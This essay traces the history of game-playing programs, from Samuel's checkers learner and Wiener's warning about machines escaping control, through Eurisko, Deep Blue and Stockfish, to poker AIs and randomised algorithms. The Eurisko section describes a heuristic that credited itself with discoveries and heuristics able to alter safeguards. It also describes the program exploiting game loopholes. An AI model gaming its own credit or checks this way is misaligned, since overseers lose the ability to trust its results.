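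Better search accounted for part of the later progress. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes how the program skipped lines of play that one side or the other would never allow. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, a name unrelated to his two players. In an example with eight possible moves at each turn, ideal pruning would let the machine look about ten moves ahead by evaluating 66,000 positions in five minutes. Without pruning, it would need to evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than 1,000 hours.

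The program's learning reached a plateau, which Samuel attributed to an inadequate list of terms. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". The program could select, combine and weigh the terms on his list, but it had no effective way to invent new ones, and Samuel had made no progress on this defect since 1959.

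### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and appeared in *Science* the following May. In it, Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

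Wiener's example was a checkers program that could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, slightly longer than Samuel's own figure. He thought such programs showed originality in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and even in how they weighted different factors. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they might do so too late. A driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before stopping the car, even if the brakes work. Wiener also compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients fall because they cannot sense the position of their limbs, though their muscles are sound. Similarly, people may have a switch that would stop a machine but lack the information they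 need to know when to use it.

The danger grows when the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that learned to conduct nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene in time, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

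Wiener's essay appeared as automation was spreading quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years. Hong, a historian, treats the essay as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, when critics feared that technology was becoming independent of human control.

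### Samuel's reply and what "put in" means

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

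Samuel is right if "put in" means that the machine's behaviour is determined, because his learning rule had no hidden source of behaviour. But other people also put things in. The program learned partly from games against them, so its development depended on moves that Samuel did not choose.

Samuel is wrong if "put in" means that the programmer knew the result. His 1959 summary described the correct signs and weights of the terms as "unknown and unspecified". After 42 games in the second series, a term combining mobility with control of the centre had the largest weight. Samuel had defined the term, but it reached the top through the games. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a later defence of a view like his, describes a computer as something that "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This description fits Samuel's rule for adjusting the weights much better than the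 weights themselves, which nobody had thought of beforehand.

The programming error in the second series is also awkward for Samuel's position. Someone had put in an instruction that stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula, without intending that result. Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this case, because a machine that carries out a faulty instruction is not malfunctioning.

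Samuel's claim about intentions has a similar weakness, because an aim can follow from a programmer's instructions without being one the programmer would accept. Samuel made piece advantage count in the program's favour, so it is reasonable to trace its aims back to him. But if he had reversed the sign of that term by mistake, every clever way of losing pieces would also have followed from his rules. The owner of the bottle factory is in the same position. Wiener's warning therefore requires neither magic nor machines with wills of their own.

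### A program more capable than its programmer

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called it "indubitably true" that computers do only what people program them to do, but wrote that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it" about their limits. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) reprints the passage, crediting it only to "a well-known researcher". Simon compared the program to a person's biological endowment, which changes through contact with the world and lets the person think, learn and create. He argued that a computer that did these things would also do so because of its program, which would respond to its surroundings, diagnose its own failures and change itself to do better.

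The article, adapted partly from the introduction to *Computers and Thought*, applies the argument to intelligence and rejects the idea that a program can be no more intelligent than its programmer. A programmer may write general rules for learning without being able to foresee their results after millions of operations and many encounters with a task. He also may not be able to carry out the same operations as well in his own head.

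Samuel's checkers program took 7.5 milliseconds to evaluate one position with 16 terms, so a move of about 30 seconds left time for at most 4,000 evaluations. Samuel could have worked out any of them by hand, but he could not have done thousands during a game or easily predicted how a long series of games would change the weights. Calling the program more intelligent than Samuel would be an exaggeration, because it surpassed him at only one game and he had provided its goal and list of features.

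### Whether the warning about speed survives

Samuel's reply does little to refute Wiener's point about speed. Even if a machine is fully determined, people may not have time to work out what it is doing, and a complete record of its steps does not help if the harm is already done.

The checkers program is a poor example of this danger. It took about half a minute to choose a move, and an operator could change its settings or return it to an earlier state. Its moves had no irreversible effects outside the game. Wiener showed that the program's maker could not foresee its play, but he was too quick to infer a loss of control from this. His argument is stronger for machines that act quickly and have effects that people cannot undo. Even then, people might be able to limit what the machine can do, or build in an automatic stop, without understanding each of its decisions.

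Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He returned to the dispute almost twenty years later, in draft comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier and more optimistic paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". He conceded that Wiener had underestimated computers, especially in storing and processing information, and suspected that recent advances in computer chips would have worried Wiener even more.

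The two men agreed about the source of the danger more than these remarks suggest. In the earlier paper, Wiener had located it in machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", a conclusion Samuel still considered valid in 1981. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the risk of computers getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness". He and Samuel disagreed about whether people would notice and correct their mistakes in time. The disaster had not happened by 1981, which was evidence about the machines people had built and how they had used them, but weaker evidence about faster machines with more freedom to act, such as the AI agents involved in the incidents of 2026.

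## Eurisko and Deep Blue: two victories and who was credited

Samuel's checkers program could reweight the terms on his list, but it had no good way to invent new ones. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to overcome this kind of limit with Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, could create and revise other heuristics. It designed the fleets that won a US national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using rules that people had mostly written by hand. In both cases people kept adjusting the system between runs or games, which made it hard to say whether they or the program deserved credit for the win.

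### How Eurisko changed its own rules

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stored everything it worked with, from weapon types to ship-design rules, as records with labelled entries. One entry, called Worth, rated the item's usefulness from 0 to 1,000. The program picked a topic and a task within it, then applied whichever heuristics seemed relevant. Heuristics were stored in the same format, so the program could also apply them to each other.

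For example, one of Eurisko's heuristics, H12, had often succeeded. Following another heuristic, which was to generalise anything that had often succeeded, the program replaced "and" with "or" in H12's preliminary test for relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising that kind of test at all. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each only with some probability and recorded how well it worked. The first prohibition and a variant of the second became permanent.

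Revision of this kind could also go wrong. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This failure of credit assignment was hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard in the program's code. Lenat eventually put some of the code in a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not change. Samuel had kept piece advantage out of his program's reach for a similar reason.

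Another new heuristic was to delete every heuristic the machine had written. Because the machine had written this one too, it was among the first deleted, which ended the problem. Lenat had foreseen neither fault. He fixed the first by studying and changing the program, but the second ended by luck.

### A fleet of ninety-six ships

In the tournament game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic warships, and the rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, much like the fleets most human players entered. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. A fleet could contain up to 100 different designs.

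At first the program changed the designs at random. After each simulated battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule held up, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. It used the successful rules to limit the changes it tried next. This resembles Ashby's scheme of random variation followed by selection, except that the variation became less random as the program learned.

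Lenat compared the two kinds of variation in a separate simulation of evolving animals. The animals improved "almost not at all" under random mutation and quickly when heuristics guided it. A heuristic might, for instance, make the program more likely to change two traits together if they had improved together before. Lenat does not report the number of trials, so the size of the gain is unknown, but the result suggests that random changes alone would not have improved the fleets much either.

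The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle against about 20 large ships, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships and the enemy lost five in the first exchange of fire, leaving 81 against 15. The next exchange left 70 against 11, and after three more the enemy had no ships left. Several opponents resigned early, one of them before a shot had been fired, after doing some calculations.

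Some of the oddest ships came from accidents. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor of a bad fleet because the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko made such a ship standard in its designs, then looked for something that could destroy it in case an opponent had one too. Eurisko also exploited the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight as before.

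Lenat admitted that these were loopholes in the game and had little to do with real naval warfare. The rules determined every one of them, but the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen them. The organisers closed several for 1982, for instance by banning the repair of damaged ships. Eurisko then designed a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again.

Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg add in a wiki entry that the organisers threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered a third time, and that he agreed to stay away. In his own paper, which he revised after the 1982 win, Lenat mentions no threat and looks forward to the next year's contest. The threat may have come after he revised the paper.

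### Sixty per cent for Lenat

Eurisko usually ran overnight on one or more Xerox computers. Each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. The fleet work had taken 1,300 hours of computing by the time he wrote the paper, so he may have intervened about a hundred times.

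Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, adding that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them. He recognised the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted an enormous amount of the program's time. In the 1981 final, he also explained to his opponent how the unhittable ship could hold off defeat while the other ships went for repairs, and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

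The percentages are a judgment, since Lenat did not measure either contribution. To measure them, he would have needed to run Eurisko without the morning inspections and to try the task himself with only the battle simulator. Even the first experiment would not measure the contribution of entering the game's concepts and the starting fleet. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks it likely that Lenat won and that Eurisko was a tool for tedious calculations. The title of the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* is at the other extreme.

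The lifeboat and the crews of 101 are hard to reconcile with the tool view, if Lenat's account of their origin is right. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament, so he had no expertise to pass on. But his morning choices affected which rules survived to guide the next night's search, and the paper does not say which of the final designs depended on those choices.

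### What AM discovered and what Lenat read into it

A similar question had come up about Eurisko's predecessor, AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat described in his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM started from basic ideas about sets and lists and used 243 heuristics to form new concepts and rate how interesting they were. It arrived at numbers, addition and multiplication. After finding that some numbers have only one pair of factors, it defined the primes. It then restricted addition to primes and produced the hypothesis that every even number is a sum of primes. This is a version of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

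Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider fault in AI research, that impressive programs appear without a clear account of how they work. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. In effect, the published accounts credited a tidy set of heuristics with results that depended partly on unexplained code. Lenat had also combined some of the 243 heuristics when he programmed them, leaving about 150 larger pieces of code.

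Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed much of AM's success to its representation of concepts as short programs in the language LISP. In an example from Lenat's 1983 paper, a definition of "set of sets" checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives "list of lists", another sensible concept. Many mathematical ideas have short definitions in LISP, so small changes to one often produce another. The same method failed when Lenat first applied it to heuristics, because they were long pieces of code and most changes made them useless. He had more success after breaking them into smaller parts.

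This reply weakens the original claim, because if useful concepts lie close together in LISP, some of the credit for finding them belongs to the language and its designers. Lenat himself wrote that AM's success looked more like a fluke when seen this way.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines how AM arrived at numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal and a looser test for whether they were the same length. From these it made an operation that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that all lists of four elements became T, T, T, T. Lenat named the resulting class of lists "Numbers". AM could then define addition on these lists, but Lenat made the link between a row of Ts and the idea of a quantity.

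In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that Lenat had by then attributed AM's success and later stagnation first to its heuristics, then to its representation, and finally to its lack of everyday knowledge, and that nobody had properly tested any of these explanations. Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations produced so many interesting concepts that a brute-force search would have found them with a tolerable amount of computation. As partial evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had used exhaustive search to rediscover many of AM's concepts, including multiplication, square roots and logarithms. If Dietterich was right, AM needed neither random search nor especially clever guidance.

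*Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) acknowledges this criticism but still credits Lenat with showing that heuristics for mathematical discovery can be written down formally. Ritchie (1991), however, noted in *Learning from am* how little later research had built on AM, and thought researchers could learn about method from the difficulty of repeating or extending its results.

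### Deep Blue and its human helpers

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in New York in May 1997, having lost to him in Philadelphia the year before. It chose moves by minimax, as Samuel's program had, but examined far more positions. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined about 126 million positions a second on average during the match. That is nearly 23 billion in three minutes, whereas Samuel's program had time for about 4,000.

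Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors explored the first moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to 480 chips, which Hsu had designed to generate moves and score positions in hardware. Except for lines that alpha-beta pruning let it skip, the machine searched every legal move to a basic depth of about 12 half-moves (single turns by one player). It followed checks, captures and other forcing moves much further.

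The chips' evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file or gaps in the pawns around a king. People chose the features and set most of the weights, though automatic tuning adjusted a few. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine for months and pointed out what it misjudged. He and three other grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, prepared a library of opening moves, which the machine could play without working them out.

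The match rules allowed the team to change the program between games. In a 2009 interview with the magazine *New in Chess*, Illescas said that on the morning of the sixth and last game, the team had programmed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight if Kasparov played a particular pawn move in one opening. Kasparov played it that afternoon, Deep Blue sacrificed the knight, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. If Illescas remembered correctly, people had chosen the most important move of the deciding game a few hours in advance. The machine still had to find the moves that turned the sacrifice into a win.

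### A suspected human hand and a strange rook move

Kasparov suspected a different kind of help, human intervention during play. In game 2 Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made quiet moves that shut down his counterplay. He thought no computer would play like that. He compared the game to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal, which the footballer had scored with his hand, and asked to see the machine's logs. IBM denied any intervention and later published the logs. It also turned down a rematch and retired the machine, so the suspicion persisted.

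No evidence has emerged that a human chose moves during a game. Kasparov also became less suspicious. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he re-examined the match using modern chess programs and ended up with more respect for the Deep Blue team and a lower opinion of his own play. He had resigned game 2 in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw.

A story about game 1 offers another explanation for Kasparov's state of mind. Deep Blue was losing when, on its 44th move, it shifted a rook for no apparent reason. It resigned a move later. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Kasparov and his helpers concluded the machine must have calculated that the natural alternative led to checkmate more than 20 moves later. Campbell told Silver that a fault in the program caused the move. The program had failed to select a move, so a safety routine picked one at random.

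Silver suggested that this misreading led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue and to resign too early the next day. Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him, and the account of the fault rests largely on what Campbell said 15 years later. The strong quiet moves in game 2 would be enough to explain why he took the machine so seriously. The fault is easier to accept than its supposed effect on him. It also illustrates the problem with Turing's appeal to surprise, because observers could not tell from the move whether it came from a programming error or deep foresight.

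The prizes went to Deep Blue's makers. IBM took the winner's $700,000, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Hsu described the contest as one between people in two roles, the performer and the toolmaker. That seems fair for purpose and design, since the machine had no part in setting either. But none of its makers could have beaten Kasparov, and no grandmaster could have checked all the lines it examined before a single move. The team therefore won in the sense that a car's engineers win a race, which does not mean they knew the moves.

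### Stockfish and the place of chance

Deep Blue did not rely on random choice, except in the faulty rook move if Silver's account is right. Its success shows that a machine can play chess at the highest level without stochastic search, but does not settle Ashby's narrower question about judgment, because Deep Blue also looked much further ahead than its designers could.

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, still uses look-ahead search with pruning. In 2020 it began to score positions with a small neural network whose weights come from training, and in 2023 its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation function, whose weights people had chosen.

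The network has to be fast because the search runs it millions of times. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares in relation to each king. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program updates its previous result for the first and largest layer by subtracting the weights for the squares that pieces have left and adding those for the squares they have reached. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu introduced this design in 2018 for shogi, a relative of chess.

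At full strength, Stockfish does not use chance to choose its moves. It picks randomly among good moves only when it is set to play more weakly against humans. It labels positions in its memory with pseudo-random numbers, but these come from a fixed seed. It also varies the score of drawn positions very slightly, based on the number of positions it has searched, so that it does not treat all repetitions alike.

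Stockfish therefore repeats itself exactly when it runs on one thread (a single stream of computation) and searches a fixed number of positions. Its developers rely on this when they tidy the code without meaning to change its behaviour. Stockfish must then search exactly the same number of positions in a standard test as it did before.

When a chess program searches with several threads, its move can differ from run to run. The threads explore the same position and share a table of results. When one thread reaches a position that another has just scored, it can use that score if it is already in the table. Otherwise it searches the position itself, perhaps to a different depth, and its later searches may change as a result. The operating system and the hardware affect this timing, so the program and the chess position alone do not determine the move. A time limit can have the same effect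 even with one thread, because one run may get slightly further than another before time runs out. Deep Blue's parallel processors also made its moves difficult to reproduce.

From the second half of 2020 through 2025, Stockfish won every main season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between chess programs. Its usual rival has been Leela Chess Zero, which follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself. Stockfish's developers have trained its network largely on positions from Leela's games, so the two programs are not entirely separate.

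Chance matters more in how people build Stockfish than in how it plays. Training starts the network from random weights and feeds it positions in shuffled order. To tune the program's other settings, the developers shift many of them at once in random directions, play the altered versions against each other, and move the settings towards the winner's. Volunteers' computers then test proposed changes over thousands of games.

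## Poker and the proofs about when random choice helps

Stockfish can play chess at full strength without random choices, but in some games any player whose choices follow a pattern is at a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player loses every round if the opponent can predict their choices. Choosing by the toss of a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, even if the opponent knows about the tossing.

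A player who tosses a coin also cannot expect to do better than even. Against someone who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a player who wants a match should always show heads and win 60 per cent of the rounds. Tossing protects against a better guesser. *Why Be Random?*, by the philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), gives the example of a penalty kick in football. A kicker with no time to out-think the goalkeeper can still have an even chance of picking the side the goalkeeper leaves open by choosing at random.

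A *mixed strategy* is a rule that gives several actions fixed probabilities. When both players choose by tossing fair coins, neither can gain by alone switching to another strategy, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average.

### Why bluffing has to be irregular

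Suppose there is $100 in a poker pot, and Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $100 or check, in which case the better hand wins the pot. If she bets, Bob can call or fold. Ann always bets her unbeatable hand, so her only decision is how often to bluff with the worthless one.

| Ann bluffs with a worthless hand | Her average gain if Bob always folds to a bet | Her average gain if Bob always calls |
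|---|---:|---:|
| Never | $50 | $100 |
| Half the time | $75 | $75 |
| Always | $100 | $50 |

If Bob knows that Ann never bluffs, he folds whenever she bets. If he knows that she always bluffs, he calls. Either way she gets $50. If she bluffs half the time, she gets $75 whatever he does, so knowing her strategy doesn't help him.

Ann does not need a coin to decide when to bluff. If the lowest card is red in half of her worthless hands, she can bluff with only those hands. Even if Bob knows this fixed rule, he cannot see the card. The shuffle supplies the unpredictability, so a deterministic player can play what is, from Bob's point of view, a mixed strategy.

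### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. They explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that the program first worked on a simplified version of the game, which treated similar hands and bet sizes alike. It played simulated hands against itself, starting with completely random choices, and kept a total called *regret* for each action at each decision.

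Suppose that folding, calling and raising return −50, 40 and 70 in one simulation, and the program currently chooses each with probability 1/3. The average return is 20, so the program adds −70 to the regret for folding, 20 to the regret for calling and 50 to the regret for raising. If the totals started at zero, a standard version of the method would next call with probability 2/7, raise with probability 5/7 and not fold. Later simulations change these totals as the opponent's strategy changes. In two-player games of this kind, the average of all the strategies used approaches an equilibrium.

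Libratus used the resulting plan early in a hand. From the third of the four betting rounds onward, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Each night it also computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and its plan covered poorly. Deep Blue's team had changed their program by hand between games, whereas Libratus made many of these repairs itself, using a procedure its designers had written.

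In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 such matches.

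Brown and Sandholm also tried removing the actions that the plan rarely chose. Against an older program, the simplified plan scored 18 ± 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with −8 ± 15 for the original plan. The ranges overlap, but Brown and Sandholm report that such pruning generally helps against opponents that do not adjust. It also makes the program more predictable, so an opponent that does adjust can exploit it more. The full program did not use pruning in the last two betting rounds.

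Pluribus followed in 2019 and played against five opponents at once. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, and Pluribus's method might not find one anyway. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), therefore judged the program by its results. In 10,000 hands against five professionals, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, in which five copies of Pluribus faced one professional at a time, it won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus because these margins are only about twice their standard errors.

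Ordinary chess-style look-ahead would have failed in both programs. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent picks each option a third of the time will calculate that always playing rock scores zero on average, the same as any other strategy. If it then always plays rock, the opponent can switch to paper and win every round. Pluribus guarded against this by allowing each player four ways of continuing beyond the limit of its search. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, balancing its bets and bluffs across them, before acting on its real hand.

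Pluribus learned without any human games. As experts advise, it gradually stopped only matching the big blind as its first action, except from the seat that had already paid half of it. Professionals generally regard it as a mistake to bet first in a new round after calling in the previous one, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do.

### Poker programs after Pluribus

Professional players now train with poker programs, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The annual competition between such programs ended in 2018. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells poker training software, describes a public service for testing new poker programs. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that the company's own program beat Slumbot, the last winner of the competition, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

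Language models have been less reliable at poker. Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that imitating good play and further training improved a model's style of reasoning but did not make its play accurate enough. The model did better when it could call a separate program that computes equilibrium strategies. *PokerSkill* claims expert-level play without such a program, by giving language models written poker knowledge. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, which also involves hidden information because each player sees only part of the board.

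### When a fixed plan is good enough

In ordinary chess and checkers both players see everything, so a player who could calculate far enough would have no reason to randomise. Using minimax, such a player could in principle work back from the finished games and label every position a win, a loss or a draw, though Samuel's program applied the method only as far as it could look ahead. The best moves form a fixed strategy, and an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in full.

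This proves that such a strategy exists, but nobody has found one for chess. Real programs make mistakes, and a program that repeats a mistake can lose the same game again and again. Varying its openings protects it from an opponent who has found a winning line.

The reasoning also covers environments that involve chance, such as dice games. Suppose that an agent always knows the current state and how likely each result of an action is, and that it has finitely many states, actions and steps to consider. At the last step, each action has an average reward. Choosing at random among actions gives a weighted average of those rewards, which cannot exceed the largest. The agent can therefore fix the best action in each state at the last step, then do the same for each earlier step in turn. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation.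 This procedure produces an optimal policy that is deterministic.

An agent that does not know the payoffs can treat what it has learned as part of the state. Then even its experiments can follow a fixed optimal plan. But Icard notes that computing such a plan is often infeasible, which is one reason many learning programs explore with random noise.

### A driver who cannot remember

A fixed plan can fail when the agent lacks memory. In a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver is heading home on a motorway with two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is because he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

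Any fixed plan must therefore do the same thing at both exits. "Leave" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1. If the driver instead continues with probability *p* at each exit, he reaches the second and leaves there with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and passes both with probability *p*². His average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Choosing randomly earns him a third of a point more than the best fixed plan, but he would earn 4 if he could remember passing a single exit.

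The driver needs something that varies between the exits and does not depend on his memory. It does not have to be unpredictable, because nobody is trying to predict what he will do. He could glance at a clock and continue whenever the second hand is in the first 40 seconds of the minute. If the two readings are unrelated and equally likely to fall anywhere in the minute, this works as well as a die. An ordinary pseudo-random generator is less suitable because it has to store its current number between exits, and a driver who can store a number can count exits instead.

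Icard gives a more practical case. A machine observes coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, when both are equally likely. It can store only its current guess. The best fixed rule starts with 99 per cent and switches permanently to 90 per cent after the first tails. This rule is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57 per cent after 200, because even the 99 per cent coin eventually lands tails. If the machine instead switches back after a heads with a probability of about 3 per cent, it is right about 77 per cent of the time however long it runs. Counting the tails would do better, but needs more memory.

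Gaines described a related problem in which identical machines compete for a single resource. If two machines claim it at once, neither gets it. Two deterministic machines that start in the same state and receive the same signals will always claim together or wait together. If each claims with probability one half, exactly one claims it in half of the rounds on average. Giving the machines different serial numbers would also work, since they only need to differ from each other.

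### When an adversary sets the payoffs

More memory does not help a deterministic learner against an opponent who knows its program. Suppose that in each round the learner picks one of two options, and the opponent decides which one earns a point. The opponent works out the learner's next choice and puts the point on the other option, so after 1,000 rounds the learner has no points. At least one of the options earned a point in 500 or more of those rounds. The learner would have done better by choosing that option every time, although no learner could have known in advance which one.

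A learner that tosses a coin averages 500 points, as long as the adversary places each point without seeing the toss. A better method gradually raises the probability of choosing the option that has scored more. Over 10,000 rounds, a well-tuned version averages at most about 59 points fewer than the better option, even if the adversary knows the method. If the adversary can see the random draws in advance, this guarantee no longer holds and the learner can again score zero.

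### Random choice in computation

Many algorithms use random numbers even when there is no opponent. A short proof shows that random numbers cannot improve the average result if the inputs come from a known distribution. A randomised algorithm first draws a string of random digits and then follows fixed steps, so each possible string gives a deterministic algorithm with its own average result over the inputs. The randomised algorithm's average result is an average of these averages. At least one of the deterministic algorithms must do at least as well as that average, so one can use its string every time without a random source.

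The proof does not identify which string to use, and finding it may take more work than it saves. The chosen algorithm can also still do badly on particular inputs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an example in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). Exactly a quarter of the bits in a row of a million are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. For every deterministic method, some arrangement forces it to examine 250,001 bits. A method that examines bits at random has a 1/4 chance of finding a one each time, so it needs four on average, whatever the arrangement.

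This does not contradict the proof. If the arrangement is random, a fixed order does just as well, as Wiesner had said of a shuffled deck. The random method is better only when the user wants a guarantee for each arrangement and does not know how the arrangements are produced.

### Testing for prime numbers

For decades, checking whether a large number is prime was the standard example of a task that seemed to need randomness. Dividing a 300-digit number by every smaller candidate would take far too long. A faster method uses the fact that if *n* is prime and *a* is a smaller positive whole number, the product of *n* − 1 copies of *a* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing a factor.

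Some composite numbers pass this simple test for nearly every *a*. In the 1970s Robert Solovay, Volker Strassen, Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed stricter tests. A prime always passes the one now called the Miller–Rabin test, while an odd composite number fails it for at least three quarters of the possible values of *a*. An odd composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4²⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of passing 20 independent random trials. Miller had also found a fast deterministic version, but its correctness depended on an unproved hypothesis in number theory.

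In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur published a deterministic primality test that is always right and whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. They proved this without relying on any unproved assumption. Randomness was therefore not essential, but it remained useful because the random tests are much faster in practice.

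For numbers below 2⁶⁴, even the fast test needs no random draws, because trying the first 12 primes as values of *a* always gives the right answer. For larger numbers, a fixed list can give a wrong answer if someone chooses the number to exploit it. In 1995 François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime value of *a* below 307. A program that draws *a* at random after receiving the number is safe from this trick.

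### Whether randomness ever gives an essential speed-up

Computer scientists suspect that what happened with primes holds generally. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for randomised algorithms that may be wrong on any input with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Most researchers believe the conjecture that the two classes are the same, written P = BPP, but nobody has proved it.

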